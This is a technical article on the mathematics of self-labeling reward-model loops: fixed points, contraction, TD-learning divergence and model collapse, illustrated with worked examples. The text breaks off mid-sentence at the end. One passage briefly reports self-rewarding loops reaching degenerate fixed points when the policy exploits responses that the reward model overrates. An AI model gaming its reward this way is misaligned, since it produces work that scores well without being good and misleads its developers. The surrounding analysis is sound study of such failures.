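# When reward models trained on their own predictions converge, drift or collapse

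## Reward models, self-labels and the mathematics of repeated updates

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and scores how good the response is. Developers use reward models to train AI systems on work that no simple program can grade. A program can test whether a list is in alphabetical order, but not whether a letter of condolence is tactful. People can judge tact, but they are slow and expensive. So developers collect a limited number of human judgements, fit a reward model to them, and use it to score the far larger number of responses that the system produces during training. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the system being trained is called the policy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that in standard reinforcement learning the reward is a fixed part of the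 environment, and that RLHF replaces it with a learned model.

Human judgements remain the bottleneck in training reward models. To reduce the need for them, a reward model, or a model descended from it, can label fresh data and then be retrained on those labels, possibly many times. Each round produces a new model from the previous one. The long-run result is partly a mathematical question, because repeated updates of any kind can converge, drift, grow without bound, or converge to the wrong point. Fixed-point theory is relevant here, as is the theory of temporal-difference learning, a method in which a model also learns from its own predictions.

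### From comparisons to scores

Most human labels for reward models are comparisons: an annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The usual bridge from such marks to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If response A has score r(A) and response B has score r(B), then

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

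Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the human choices more probable. The loss for each pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is about 0.05 when the chosen response leads by 3 and about 3.05 when it trails by 3. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this training as logistic regression on reward differences.

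The predicted preference between two responses depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no predicted preference, so a score of 4.2 on its own does not show whether a response is good. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that the formula assumes preferences depend on score differences alone and are transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C will probably prefer A to C), and that real preferences violate both assumptions. Some developers skip the scores and train a model to predict directly which of two responses is better, and this kind of model is also called a reward model.

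### The self-labeling loop

Training a model on its own predictions is much older than language models. *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) surveys its many forms in classification. For reward models, the loop works as follows.

1. Train a first model on outside labels, meaning labels whose source does not depend on the model: human judgements, reference answers or mechanical checks.
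2. Gather inputs that have no labels.
3. Have a copy of the model, the labeler, predict a label for each input. These predictions are self-labels; most papers call them pseudo-labels.
4. Decide which self-labels to keep, for instance those above a confidence threshold.
5. Train on the kept self-labels, usually together with the outside labels.
6. Make the new model the labeler and return to step 2.

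In the survey's formula for step 5, the training loss is the average loss on outside labels, plus a weight times the average loss on self-labels, plus a penalty on large parameters. When the weight is zero, this is ordinary supervised learning. With no outside labels, the loop is closed. Step 4 matters because, as Amini and colleagues point out, if the first model labels the entire pool and everything goes into training, the result performs exactly like the first model, whose predictions already fit its own labels.

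The loop comes in four versions, which differ in who labels what.

In the fixed-pool version, a reward model labels pairs of responses that were collected beforehand and don't change during training. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts with a small labeled set and a large unlabeled one. The model predicts which response in each unlabeled pair is more likely to be preferred, and pairs with a confidence of at least 0.8 join the labeled set for the next round of training. The model relabels the pool each round, so a pair can lose its label or get a different one. In the survey's generic algorithm, by contrast, a self-labeled example leaves the pool permanently, so an early mistake stays in the training data.

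In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), a language model writes four responses to a new prompt and grades them itself, each out of 5, against a written rubric. The best and worst responses form a training pair, unless their grades are equal. Training on these pairs turns model t into model t + 1, which writes and grades the next batch. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a more recent formal treatment, replaces the written grade with the log-probability that the current model assigns to its own response.

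The majority-vote version uses a vote among the policy's own responses instead of a grader or separate reward model. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) draws 64 responses to a question, extracts the final answer from each, and takes the most frequent answer as the label. A response earns reward 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if not. The vote changes whenever the policy does.

In the within-response version, a later score serves as the target for an earlier one. A standard reward model produces a meaningful score only at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of a response. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) aims to make the score at every token equal the expected final score given the text so far, and adds two terms to the Bradley–Terry loss to do this. One term pulls each intermediate score towards the final score, and the other pulls it towards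 the score one token later. The same network produces both the target and the score being trained, but it computes the target from a longer stretch of the same text.

When the reward changes with the model, "train until the reward is high" is no longer a clear instruction. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) instead frames the problem as finding which equilibria exist and which of them training reaches.

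### Fixed points, gain and contraction

The update map F turns the model x before a round of labeling, selection and training into the model F(x) after it. A fixed point is a model that a round leaves unchanged, so F(x) = x. Near a fixed point, a round multiplies a small deviation by a factor called the gain.

Suppose for the moment that x is a single number, say the score gap that a reward model gives to one pair of responses. Compare two loops:

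- new x = 1 + 0.5 × old x
- new x = −0.2 + 1.1 × old x

Both have a fixed point at 2. The first has a gain of 0.5 and the second has a gain of 1.1. Both start at 3.

| Round | Gain 0.5 | Gain 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 3.21 |
| 3 | 2.125 | 3.331 |
| 5 | 2.031 | 3.611 |
| 10 | 2.001 | 4.594 |
| 50 | 2.000 | 119.391 |

The second loop looks harmless for quite a while. Its first step is smaller than that of the loop that converges, and someone who stopped after three rounds might well prefer it. If it started at exactly 2, it would stay there, but any deviation from 2 grows by a tenth each round. At a gain of exactly 1, a deviation stays the same size, so random variation in training accumulates from round to round.

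A real model has billions of parameters, and the gain can differ from one direction to another. A gain above 1 in a single direction is enough to move the model away from the fixed point, however strongly deviations in the other directions shrink. A negative gain flips the deviation to the other side of the fixed point each round, and the deviation shrinks only if the gain's magnitude is below 1, so it shrinks with a gain of −0.5 but grows with −1.1.

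Gain describes small deviations from one particular fixed point, while contraction is a property of the whole map. F is a contraction if it shrinks the distance between any two models to at most k times its previous value, for some fixed k below 1. Stefan Banach proved in 1922 that on a complete space (roughly, one with no gaps that a sequence could close in on), a contraction has exactly one fixed point, and repeated updates converge to it from every starting point. The theorem also bounds the distance to the fixed point after n rounds, which is at most kⁿ / (1 − k) times the length of the first step. For the first loop above, k is 0.5 and the first step has length 0.5, so the bound after five rounds is 0.03125, which in this case is the exact distance.

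The guarantee of convergence depends on the factor being fixed. The map new x = old x + 1 / old x, for numbers from 1 upwards, brings any two numbers closer together, but by a factor that approaches 1 as the numbers grow. It has no fixed point. Starting from 1, the steps keep shrinking, yet x is above 141 after 10,000 rounds and grows without limit. Shrinking changes between successive models therefore don't prove that the models are settling. Retraining a neural network is not guaranteed in general to be a contraction, so this has to be shown for each loop.

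### Temporal-difference learning

The proof is short for one well-known learning loop. In reinforcement learning, an agent moves from state to state and collects rewards. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that state on, with later rewards counting for less. A reward k steps later is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ, the discount, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps later counts for about a third of its size.

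Values at neighbouring states have to fit together. What the agent can expect from here is the next reward plus the discounted value of wherever it lands. This is the Bellman equation,

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)],

where s is the current state, r the reward for the next step, s′ the next state and E the average over what may happen. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates it with a corridor of three cells and a reward of 1 for stepping from the last cell onto the goal. For an agent that always walks towards the goal, with γ = 0.9, the values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1.

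Repeating the exact Bellman update finds the values without solving the equations directly. Each update puts the current guess into the right-hand side and takes the result as the next guess. In the corridor, a guess of (0, 0, 0) becomes (0, 0, 1), then (0, 0.9, 1), then (0.81, 0.9, 1), after which it stops changing. The reward first affects the value of the last cell, and its effect spreads back one cell per round.

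The exact update requires the probabilities of all possible moves, which an agent rarely knows. Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, uses single observed steps instead. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, it shifts V(s) slightly towards the target r + γV(s′), the reward plus the discounted prediction for the next state. If the current estimate for the first cell is 0.5, the estimate for the second is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.1, then the target is 0.81 and the new estimate is 0.531. A target computed from the model's own prediction is called a bootstrapped target. The Monte Carlo method instead waits until the episode ends and uses the total reward received.

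The exact update converges when γ is below 1 because it shrinks the largest difference between any two guesses. If two guesses, V and W, differ by at most d in any state and both are updated, the rewards are the same for both and cancel in the difference. This leaves γ times an average of the differences between V and W at next states. That average is at most d, so the updated guesses differ by at most γd. The update is therefore a contraction with factor γ, and by Banach's theorem it has exactly one fixed point, which repeated updates reach in the limit from any first guess. Because the update uses actual rewards, that fixed point is the true value function. The argument covers only the exact update with a separate entry for each state. TD learning can diverge when a neural network replaces the table.

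This guarantee mostly does not carry over to reward models. The proof relied on a discount that shrank the model's own contribution in every round, and its result was useful because the reward brought in new outside information each time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that RLHF implementations usually set the discount to 1, which removes this shrinking. Nikulkov's within-response training has no discount and no reward before the last token, so the only targets for an earlier score are two of the model's own later scores, the next one and the final one. Only the human comparisons at the last token anchor the scores. Without them, a model could meet all of its targets perfectly by giving every stretch of text the same score.

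### Four outcomes, and a separate question

After many rounds, a loop can end in one of four ways, though a single model may behave differently in different directions.

- Convergence: successive models stop differing. The loop with gain 0.5 settles at 2.
- Drift: the model moves in directions that no outside label constrains, where the gain is about 1. The average score over all responses to a prompt wanders from round to round, because Bradley–Terry comparisons are blind to it.
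- Divergence: scores or parameters grow without bound. The loop with gain 1.1 multiplies its distance from the fixed point by more than 100 in 50 rounds.
- Collapse: the loop converges to a degenerate fixed point. A language model in a majority-vote loop answers "7" to every question, every vote is unanimous, and every response earns full reward.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes how self-rewarding loops reach degenerate fixed points when the policy exploits responses that the reward model overrates and the reward model then retrains on the policy's output.

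Banach's theorem guarantees that repeating a contraction leads to a single fixed point, but not that this fixed point is the right answer. The Bellman update converges to the right answer because its rewards come from the environment, whereas a loop that trains on its own labels has no such outside source of information.

In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse majority votes on questions with two possible answers. They distinguish two sources of error. The vote may differ from the model's most frequent answer because of chance in sampling, or that most frequent answer may itself be wrong. Drawing more samples reduces only the first. By their bounds, a vote over 301 samples is wrong at most 0.3% of the time if each sample is right with probability 0.6, but at least 99.7% of the time if that probability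 is 0.4. The vote looks equally decisive in both cases, and the researchers conclude that, without outside labels, there is in general no way to tell which case applies.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rewards a model derives from its own confidence or agreement all lead to sharpening, which means they shift probability to the answers the model already favours. Sharpening helps where the model's initial confidence goes with correctness and does harm elsewhere. Repeated training compounds the effect, as a toy loop shows in which there are two answers, one of them right, and each round squares the odds between them. If the right answer starts at probability 0.6, it rises to 0.69, 0.84, 0.96 and 0.998. If it starts at 0.4, it falls to 0.31, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.002. The map has fixed points at 0, ½ and 1, with gain 2 at the middle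 one and gain 0 at the two ends, so it is not a contraction, and where it converges depends on the starting point. Both runs converge at the same speed and with the same growing confidence, so no measurement of speed, agreement or confidence inside the loop can distinguish them.

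## Write the loop as an update and compute its fixed points

We were given the update map for the toy loop that squares the odds. For a real loop, we have to derive the map from the training procedure, and we can do this exactly in only one case, a linear model trained with squared error. Most of the theory of models trained on their own predictions starts from this case. Some of the results carry over to reward models built on language models, although those are far more complicated.

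### Deriving the update

Describe each prompt and response by a vector of features φ, such as the response's length or the number of sources it cites. A linear reward model gives the response the score θ·φ, which multiplies each feature by a parameter and adds up the results. An outside label y is a numerical rating, and a self-label is the score θₜ·φ from the model before the round. (For comparisons, let φ be the difference between the two responses' features and y the difference between their ratings.)

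A round chooses the θ that minimizes

w × mean of (y − θ·φ)² + (1 − w) × mean of (θₜ·φ − θ·φ)² + r‖θ‖².

The first mean runs over the labeled data and the second over the self-labeled data. The weight on outside labels, w, lies between 0 and 1. The last term is a ridge penalty, r times the sum of the squared parameters, which pulls them all towards zero. Apart from scaling, this is the self-training objective from the survey by Amini and colleagues.

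At the minimum the derivative with respect to θ is zero, which gives the update:

θₜ₊₁ = (wA + (1 − w)B + rI)⁻¹ (wb + (1 − w)Bθₜ).

Here A is the second-moment matrix of the labeled data, the mean of φφᵀ. It measures how strongly the labeled examples vary in each direction, and therefore how much evidence they provide about that direction. B is the same matrix for the self-labeled data, b is the mean of yφ, and I is the identity matrix.

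Only one term contains the old model. If two starting models differ by δ, then after one round they differ by Gδ, where

G = (wA + (1 − w)B + rI)⁻¹ (1 − w)B.

This is the gain matrix. Its eigenvectors are the directions in which a round only rescales a deviation, and its eigenvalues are the gains in those directions. They all lie between 0 and 1. To prove it, suppose Gv = gv. Multiply both sides by the matrix that G inverts, and then by vᵀ:

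(1 − w)vᵀBv = g × (w vᵀAv + (1 − w)vᵀBv + r‖v‖²).

The left side is the pull of the self-labels in direction v. The bracket on the right contains the same pull again, plus the pull of the outside labels and that of the penalty. So

g = self-label pull / (self-label pull + outside-label pull + penalty pull).

Each pull is a nonnegative weight times a sum or mean of squares, so g lies between 0 and 1, inclusive. (The eigenvalues are real because G is similar to a symmetric matrix.) The gain can be exactly 1 only if there is a direction in which neither the outside labels nor the penalty pulls. If there is no such direction, the update is a contraction when distances are weighted by the matrix wA + (1 − w)B + rI. By Banach's theorem, the loop then has a single fixed point and converges to it from any start.

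The proof requires the same B in both places, so the model must fit each self-label at the input where it made the prediction. If the model fits a target from one input at another, or rounds its predictions to hard labels, the two pulls no longer match and the gain can exceed 1.

### Without outside labels, nothing moves except the noise

If w = 0, r = 0 and the self-labeled data vary in every direction, the update becomes θₜ₊₁ = B⁻¹Bθₜ = θₜ. Every model, good or bad, is then a fixed point, which is why He and colleagues filter their self-labels by confidence.

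Standing still would be merely useless. But no training run is exact. The pool is a finite sample, the order of the examples is random, and a model that samples its verdicts will sometimes give a different one. Suppose each round adds an independent error with standard deviation s in some direction. The variance of the accumulated error then follows

Vₜ₊₁ = g²Vₜ + s².

When the gain g is 1, the variance after n rounds is ns², so the model follows a random walk and its typical distance from the start grows as s√n. When g is below 1, the variance levels off at s²/(1 − g²). The typical error settles at 2.3 times the single-round error for g = 0.9 and at 7.1 times for g = 0.99. For g = 1, it reaches 10 times the single-round error after 100 rounds and keeps growing.

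Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe (2024) prove a version of this for linear regression in *Model Collapse Demystified*. Each model labels new inputs, and the next model trains only on those labels with random noise added. With d parameters, T examples per round and label noise of variance σ², each round adds about σ²d/(T − d) to the test error. One of their simulated settings has 300 parameters, 600 examples per round and noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, so the formula gives an extra 0.04 per round. After enough rounds, the model does worse than one that predicts zero for everything. Larger datasets only slow the growth in error. Even if the amount of data increases in proportion to the round number, the error grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

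*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compares linear loops and finds that the error grows linearly when each round's data replaces the old data, but stays bounded when the new data is added to the old. According to *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024), the bound is about 1.645 times the error of the model trained only on real data, however many rounds follow. In round n, the newest batch is 1/n of the pool, so its noise moves the model 1/n as far and adds 1/n² as much variance. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … converges to π²/6, or about 1.645. The original outside labels stay in the pool, though their share shrinks towards zero.

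All these results assume that every batch of self-labels adds fresh noise. A reward model that records its exact score as the label adds less noise than that, because only the training is random.

Outside labels stop the random walk by lowering the gain. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (Garg, Bhattacharya and Sur, 2025) studies linear models with more parameters than examples, trained each round on a mixture with weight w on outside labels. Without a penalty, the gain g is 1 − w in the directions that the data cover, so 1 − g² equals w(2 − w), which is the denominator in the paper's formula for the long-run variance. At w = 0 the error grows without limit. If the same outside labels return every round, the best w is 1, because self-labels add only noise. If new outside labels arrive every round, the best w is about 0.618, because the old model's predictions preserve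 information from earlier labels that have left the training set.

### The fixed point has a larger penalty

To find the fixed point, set θₜ₊₁ = θₜ = θ. The term (1 − w)Bθ now stands on both sides and cancels, which leaves

(wA + rI)θ = wb, or equivalently (A + (r/w)I)θ = b.

This is ridge regression on the outside labels alone, with penalty r/w instead of r. If outside labels carry 10% of the weight, the effective penalty is ten times what the developer set. *Even your Teacher Needs Guidance* (Borup and Andersen, 2021) proves the same formula for kernel regression, a nonlinear relative of this model, when outside labels and self-labels share the same inputs. Borup and Andersen add that the distance to the limit shrinks geometrically and that fewer than ten rounds were usually enough in their example.

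B does not appear in the fixed point, so the self-labeled data affect how fast the loop converges but not where it converges. Discarding the self-labels and raising the penalty would produce the same model as running the loop to convergence. So if a converged loop has learned something from its unlabeled data, the cause must be something the equation leaves out, such as a filter on the self-labels or the rounding of predictions to hard labels.

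The simplest example has one parameter and A = B = b = 1, so an unpenalized fit to the outside labels alone gives θ = 1. An ordinary ridge fit with r = 0.1 gives 1/1.1 ≈ 0.909. If the loop starts there with w = 0.1, each round replaces θ with (0.1 + 0.9θ)/1.1. The gain is 0.9/1.1 ≈ 0.82 and the fixed point is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.5. With w = 0, each round divides θ by 1.1.

| Round | w = 0.5 | w = 0.1 | w = 0 |
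|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| 1 | 0.868 | 0.835 | 0.826 |
| 2 | 0.849 | 0.774 | 0.751 |
| 5 | 0.835 | 0.650 | 0.564 |
| 10 | 0.833 | 0.555 | 0.350 |
| 20 | 0.833 | 0.507 | 0.135 |
| 50 | 0.833 | 0.500 | 0.008 |

A loop with a few outside labels and a loop with none are both contractions that converge to the wrong value. They look much alike for the first two rounds. By round 20, the loop with a few outside labels has almost settled at about half the correct value, while the loop with none is still approaching zero.

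The penalty shrinks some directions more than others, so it can change the reward model's rankings as well as its confidence. In a direction where the labeled data have second moment a, the fixed point keeps the fraction a/(a + r/w) of the unpenalized value, so features that rarely vary shrink the most. Uniform shrinkage would only make the model less confident. Halving every score, for instance, would leave all rankings intact but reduce a Bradley–Terry gap of 3 to 1.5, which lowers the predicted preference from 95% to 82%.

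This can reverse a ranking. Suppose there are two uncorrelated features, length with a second moment of 4 and invented sources with a second moment of 0.1. Response A deserves 1 point more than response B for its length and 2.5 points less for an invented source, so B should win by 1.5. An ordinary fit with penalty 0.1 keeps 98% of the length effect and 50% of the source effect, so B wins by 0.27. At the fixed point for w = 0.1, the effective penalty is 1, so the model keeps 80% of the length effect but only 9% of the source effect, and A wins by 0.57.

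The cancellation behind r/w also occurs in nonlinear models. At a fixed point the model already predicts its own labels, so the self-label part of the loss has zero gradient, and the gradients from the outside labels and the penalty must cancel. The same reasoning applies to the Bradley–Terry loss with any differentiable model, as long as the self-labels are predicted probabilities not rounded to 0 or 1. This identifies the loop's possible fixed points, but doesn't show that a neural network will reach one.

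### When repetition helps: self-distillation

Self-distillation is a loop that reuses the original training inputs. A first model, the teacher, learns from the true labels. A student with the same architecture then learns from the teacher's predictions, sometimes mixed with the true labels, and becomes the next teacher. In experiments, the student often did better than its teacher on new data, which was puzzling because the student received no new information.

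*Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) explains this for kernel regression when the students see only predictions (w = 0). Each round multiplies the component of the solution in every direction by a/(a + r), where a is the strength of the data in that direction. With r = 0.1 and strengths of 4, 1 and 0.1, the factors are 0.98, 0.91 and 0.5. After ten rounds, 78% of the first component, 39% of the second and 0.1% of the third remain. Repetition therefore removes the components with the least support from the data first. Early on this tends to help, because weakly supported components often consist largely of fitted noise. Later it removes real structure, and eventually every component goes to zero.

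In their own version, the penalty changes from round to round so that each fit just meets a fixed error tolerance. The collapse then happens at a definite point, when the labels are so small that predicting zero is within the tolerance. They prove that this takes at least (r − 1)/κ rounds, where r is the typical label size divided by the typical allowed error, and κ is the ratio of the largest strength to the smallest. For labels of size 1, an allowed error of 0.01 and a ratio of 10, at least nine rounds are safe. If the tolerance is exactly zero, each student reproduces its teacher and the labels never change.

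Mobahi and colleagues also ran chains of more than ten rounds with neural networks that classify images. Accuracy on the original training labels dropped as the rounds went on, while accuracy on new images first rose and then fell, as the theory predicts. These results support the theory for such networks but don't prove it, because the theory covers them only in the limit of very wide layers.

The term "model collapse" is used in the literature for both this shrinkage to zero and the linear growth of error that Dohmatob and colleagues describe, but the two failures need different remedies. The penalty causes the shrinkage when there are no outside labels to counteract it, even without noise. The error grows as a random walk when the gain is 1, and a penalty would limit that growth.

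Repetition can do much more when every round includes true labels and the developer tunes their weight each time. *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation* (Pareek, Du and Oh, 2024) analyses this for linear regression. An ordinary ridge fit has one setting, the penalty, which fixes the shrinkage in all directions. Each round of self-distillation adds another. After k rounds, the factor in each direction is a polynomial in that direction's a/(a + r), and the developer controls k of its coefficients through the weights. With as many rounds as directions, the developer can give each direction its own best shrinkage. In favourable cases this cuts the error by a factor close to the number of directions.

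Repetition helps only in a narrow set of cases, however. If the data are equally strong in all directions, every direction has the same a/(a + r), so any polynomial in that ratio also has the same value in every direction, and repetition gains nothing over a well-tuned ridge fit. The same is true if the true parameters are equally large in all directions, because a ridge penalty then already produces the ideal shrinkage. On an air-quality dataset, Pareek and colleagues report that squared error fell from 2.01 to 1.99 after one round and to 1.06 after two. On a dataset of household energy use, they found no improvement.

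The tuned weights also differ greatly from those in ordinary self-labeling. On the air-quality data, the best weights on the teacher's predictions were −0.9 and −16.2, which push each student away from its teacher. *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* (Dang, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) proves that one round with the best weight strictly improves on the teacher unless a small change in the teacher's penalty would make no difference to its error. The best weight is positive if the teacher's error would fall with a larger penalty, and negative if it would fall with a smaller one. This fits the formula r/w, because self-labels act as extra penalty, which helps only a model that had too little.

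Finding the best weight requires outside labels. Pareek and colleagues fit one student for each of three weights, measure the students' errors on held-out labels and draw a parabola through them. Dang and colleagues estimate the weight from the labeled training data. Neither result is evidence that a reward model improves by repeatedly labeling its own data without an outside check.

### The free constant in Bradley–Terry scores

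Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change Bradley–Terry comparisons, so the outside-label pull in that direction is zero in the formula for the gain. If the self-labels are also comparisons, their pull is zero too, and the constant stays wherever the initial weights and the randomness of training left it. If the self-labels are absolute scores and there is no penalty, the gain is exactly 1. Each round then copies the constant and adds a new error, so the constant follows a random walk.

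The constant often doesn't matter, because rankings within a prompt stay the same. The confidence threshold that He and colleagues apply is also unaffected, since it uses the predicted preference within a pair. The constant becomes a problem when someone compares scores with different constants.

Selection across prompts is one such case. If a loop keeps every response that scores above 4, it will keep too many responses to a prompt whose constant has drifted up by 2 and too few to one whose constant has drifted down by 2, whatever their quality. *Poolwise* (2026) shows that differences between prompts can account for anywhere from none to almost all of the variation in scores without changing the Bradley–Terry loss.

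The constant added to each model's scores also matters when a developer combines several reward models. A cautious developer may score each response by the lowest score any model gives it. Suppose one model prefers response A by 1 point and another prefers B by 2. If the first model's scores are all ten points lower than the second's, the minimum always comes from the first model and A wins. B wins if the second model's scores are ten points lower instead. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) concludes that the minimum and median of the models' scores are meaningless unless the constants are fixed.

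The same problem arises when one response is scored under two prompts. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) handles this case with a reward in which the constants cancel. The problem can also affect whole subject areas. If annotators compare poems with poems and programs with programs but never a poem with a program, the data provide no basis for comparing the two, as *ResponseRank* (2025) points out.

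To fix this, *Helping or Herding?* adds a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair. The penalty pulls the free direction toward zero, so its gain drops below 1 and the random walk stops. But centring each pair's scores near zero is only a convention, and it gives a prompt with two excellent responses the same average as a prompt with two terrible ones. This is enough for combining models, but it doesn't help in choosing between prompts, which requires training data with information about absolute quality. *Poolwise* notes that a regression loss on ratings supplies this information, because the loss penalizes any shift away from the prompt's average rating.

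## Check whether targets are made at the inputs where they are fitted

A linear reward model that labels its own data with exact scores has a gain of at most 1 if it fits each score at the input where it made the prediction. TD learning doesn't meet this condition, because it uses the prediction for the next state to compute a target for the current state. Researchers have known since the 1990s that TD learning can diverge even with a linear model, no noise and a reward of zero everywhere. Whether a self-labeling reward model can diverge in the same way depends on whether it fits its targets at the inputs where it made them.

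### A two-state loop that diverges

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) uses the smallest standard example to build intuition. It has two states and one parameter, w. State 1 always leads to state 2, and state 2 leads back to itself. Every reward is zero, so the true value of both states is zero. The model multiplies w by a single feature, equal to 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, so it predicts w for state 1 and 2w for state 2. Only w = 0 is correct. Let the discount be 0.99.

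Suppose w is 1. In state 1 the prediction is 1 and the target is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, so TD learning raises w. In state 2 the prediction is 2 and the target is again 1.98, so TD learning lowers w, but only slightly. Each update is proportional to the error times the feature, which gives 0.98w in state 1 and −0.02w × 2 = −0.04w in state 2. If a share d₁ of the data comes from state 1 and a share d₂ from state 2, the expected update is proportional to

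(0.98d₁ − 0.04d₂) × w.

So w shrinks only if state 2 supplies more than 0.98/1.02 of the data, or about 96%. An agent moving through these states would visit state 1 once and then stay in state 2 forever, so its own experience would easily meet this condition. If a developer instead collected equal numbers of examples from both states, w would diverge at any discount above 5/6.

The threshold is the same if each round computes all targets with the old w and then fits the new w to them by least squares. The gain is then 1.98(d₁ + 2d₂)/(d₁ + 4d₂).

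| Data from state 2 | Gain | w after 10 rounds | w after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.98 | 926 | 4.6 × 10²⁹ |
| 50% | 1.188 | 5.6 | 30 million |
| 90% | 1.017 | 1.18 | 5.3 |
| 97% | 0.998 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| 100% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

Generalization causes the problem. The two states share a parameter, so raising the prediction for state 1 raises the prediction for state 2 by twice as much, and state 2's prediction is the next target for state 1. Only updates in state 2 can correct this, and they are weak. A lookup table would not have this problem because it has a separate entry for each state.

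The result also depends on the form of the model. When van Hasselt and colleagues added one more learnable parameter, u, so that the prediction became w × (feature + u), the values at first seemed to diverge but then converged to zero.

### Why on-policy data prevents divergence

The convergence proof for a table measures the distance between two sets of predictions by their largest difference in any state. By that measure, the Bellman update shrinks distances here too. With w = 1, the predictions (1, 2) produce the targets (1.98, 1.98), so the largest distance from the true values falls from 2 to 1.98. But the second prediction is always twice the first, so no value of w matches both targets. With equal data from both states, least squares gives w = 1.188 and predictions of (1.188, 2.376). Fitting therefore raises the largest distance to 2.376, above the original 2.

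Fitting a linear model by least squares is a projection: it replaces the targets with the closest predictions the model can make. A projection never increases distances measured as least squares measures them, by the root mean square over the data. By this measure, though, the Bellman update increases the distance from the true values from 1.58 to 1.98, and the fit reduces it only to 1.88. The Bellman update can increase distances by this measure and the fit can increase them by the other, so neither measure proves anything about the two steps together.

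Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, found a measure that works for both steps. It weights each state by the stationary distribution π, the long-run share of time that the agent spends there. If the data come from the agent's own path, least squares uses the same weights, so the projection does not expand distances. The Bellman update needs a short argument. Let J(j) be the difference between two sets of predictions in state j, and let Pᵢⱼ be the probability of moving from state i to state j. The update replaces J(i) with γ times the average of J over the next states. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so

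Σᵢ π(i) (Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ J(j))² ≤ Σᵢ Σⱼ π(i) Pᵢⱼ J(j)² = Σⱼ π(j) J(j)².

The equality holds because one more step leaves the stationary distribution unchanged. Averaging over next states therefore does not expand distances, and discounting multiplies them by γ. The Bellman update followed by the projection is a contraction with factor γ, so by Banach's theorem it has a single fixed point.

TD learning takes small noisy steps instead of exact ones, but Tsitsiklis and Van Roy prove that it still converges to this fixed point with probability 1. The proof assumes data from one long run of an agent following a fixed policy, features that are not redundant, and a learning rate that falls neither too fast nor too slowly (its sum must be infinite and the sum of its squares finite).

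They also show that the error at the fixed point is at most e/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount and e is the error of the best predictions the linear model can make. This limit is 10e for a discount of 0.9 and 100e for 0.99. If the model can represent the true values exactly, e is zero and the fixed point is correct. Kolter, in *The Fixed Points of Off-Policy TD* (2011), notes that in some settings the factor improves to 1/√(1 − γ²), or about 7 for a discount of 0.99. Both factors are worst cases and grow without limit as the discount approaches 1.

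The bound is smaller when targets contain more observed reward and less prediction. A common variant, TD(λ), blends one-step targets with targets that span more steps, in proportions set by λ. The target uses one reward and one prediction at λ = 0, and only rewards at λ = 1. The factor in the bound is (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount. With γ = 0.99, it falls from 100 at λ = 0 to 10.9 at λ = 0.9 and 1 at λ = 1.

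The guarantee depends on both the data and the linear model. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy prove that for any fixed sampling distribution chosen without regard to the agent's movements, TD learning diverges for some environment and some feature. They also construct a nonlinear model that diverges on the agent's own data. Their example has three states, zero rewards and one parameter, and the model's possible predictions lie on a spiral around the correct answer. The Bellman update moves a prediction inwards but also rotates it, so the nearest point on the spiral is further out than the starting point. Kang (2026) points out in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the non-expansion property holds for linear sets of predictions, and that on other sets the nearest point may not be unique. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy called their spiral contrived and left open whether ordinary neural networks could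 diverge in this way.

### Baird's counterexample and the deadly triad

Training can diverge even when the model has enough parameters to represent any set of values, so having only one parameter does not explain why the two-state example fails. Baird (1995) gives a counterexample in *Residual Algorithms*, a common version of which has seven states and eight parameters. Every state leads to the seventh, all rewards are zero, and training updates all seven states equally often, yet the parameters grow without bound. *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error* (2021) stresses that this happens even though both the policy under evaluation and the policy that generates the data stay fixed.

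The extra parameters do help if each round freezes its targets and fits them exactly. Baird's example has eight parameters, enough to match any seven targets, so each round becomes the exact Bellman update, which converges. Freezing the targets does not make the two-state example converge, because its one parameter cannot match both targets. *Target Networks and Over-parameterization Stabilize Off-policy Bootstrapping with Function Approximation* (2024) studies this combination of frozen targets and extra parameters.

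Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, gave the name "deadly triad" to the three ingredients that these examples share:

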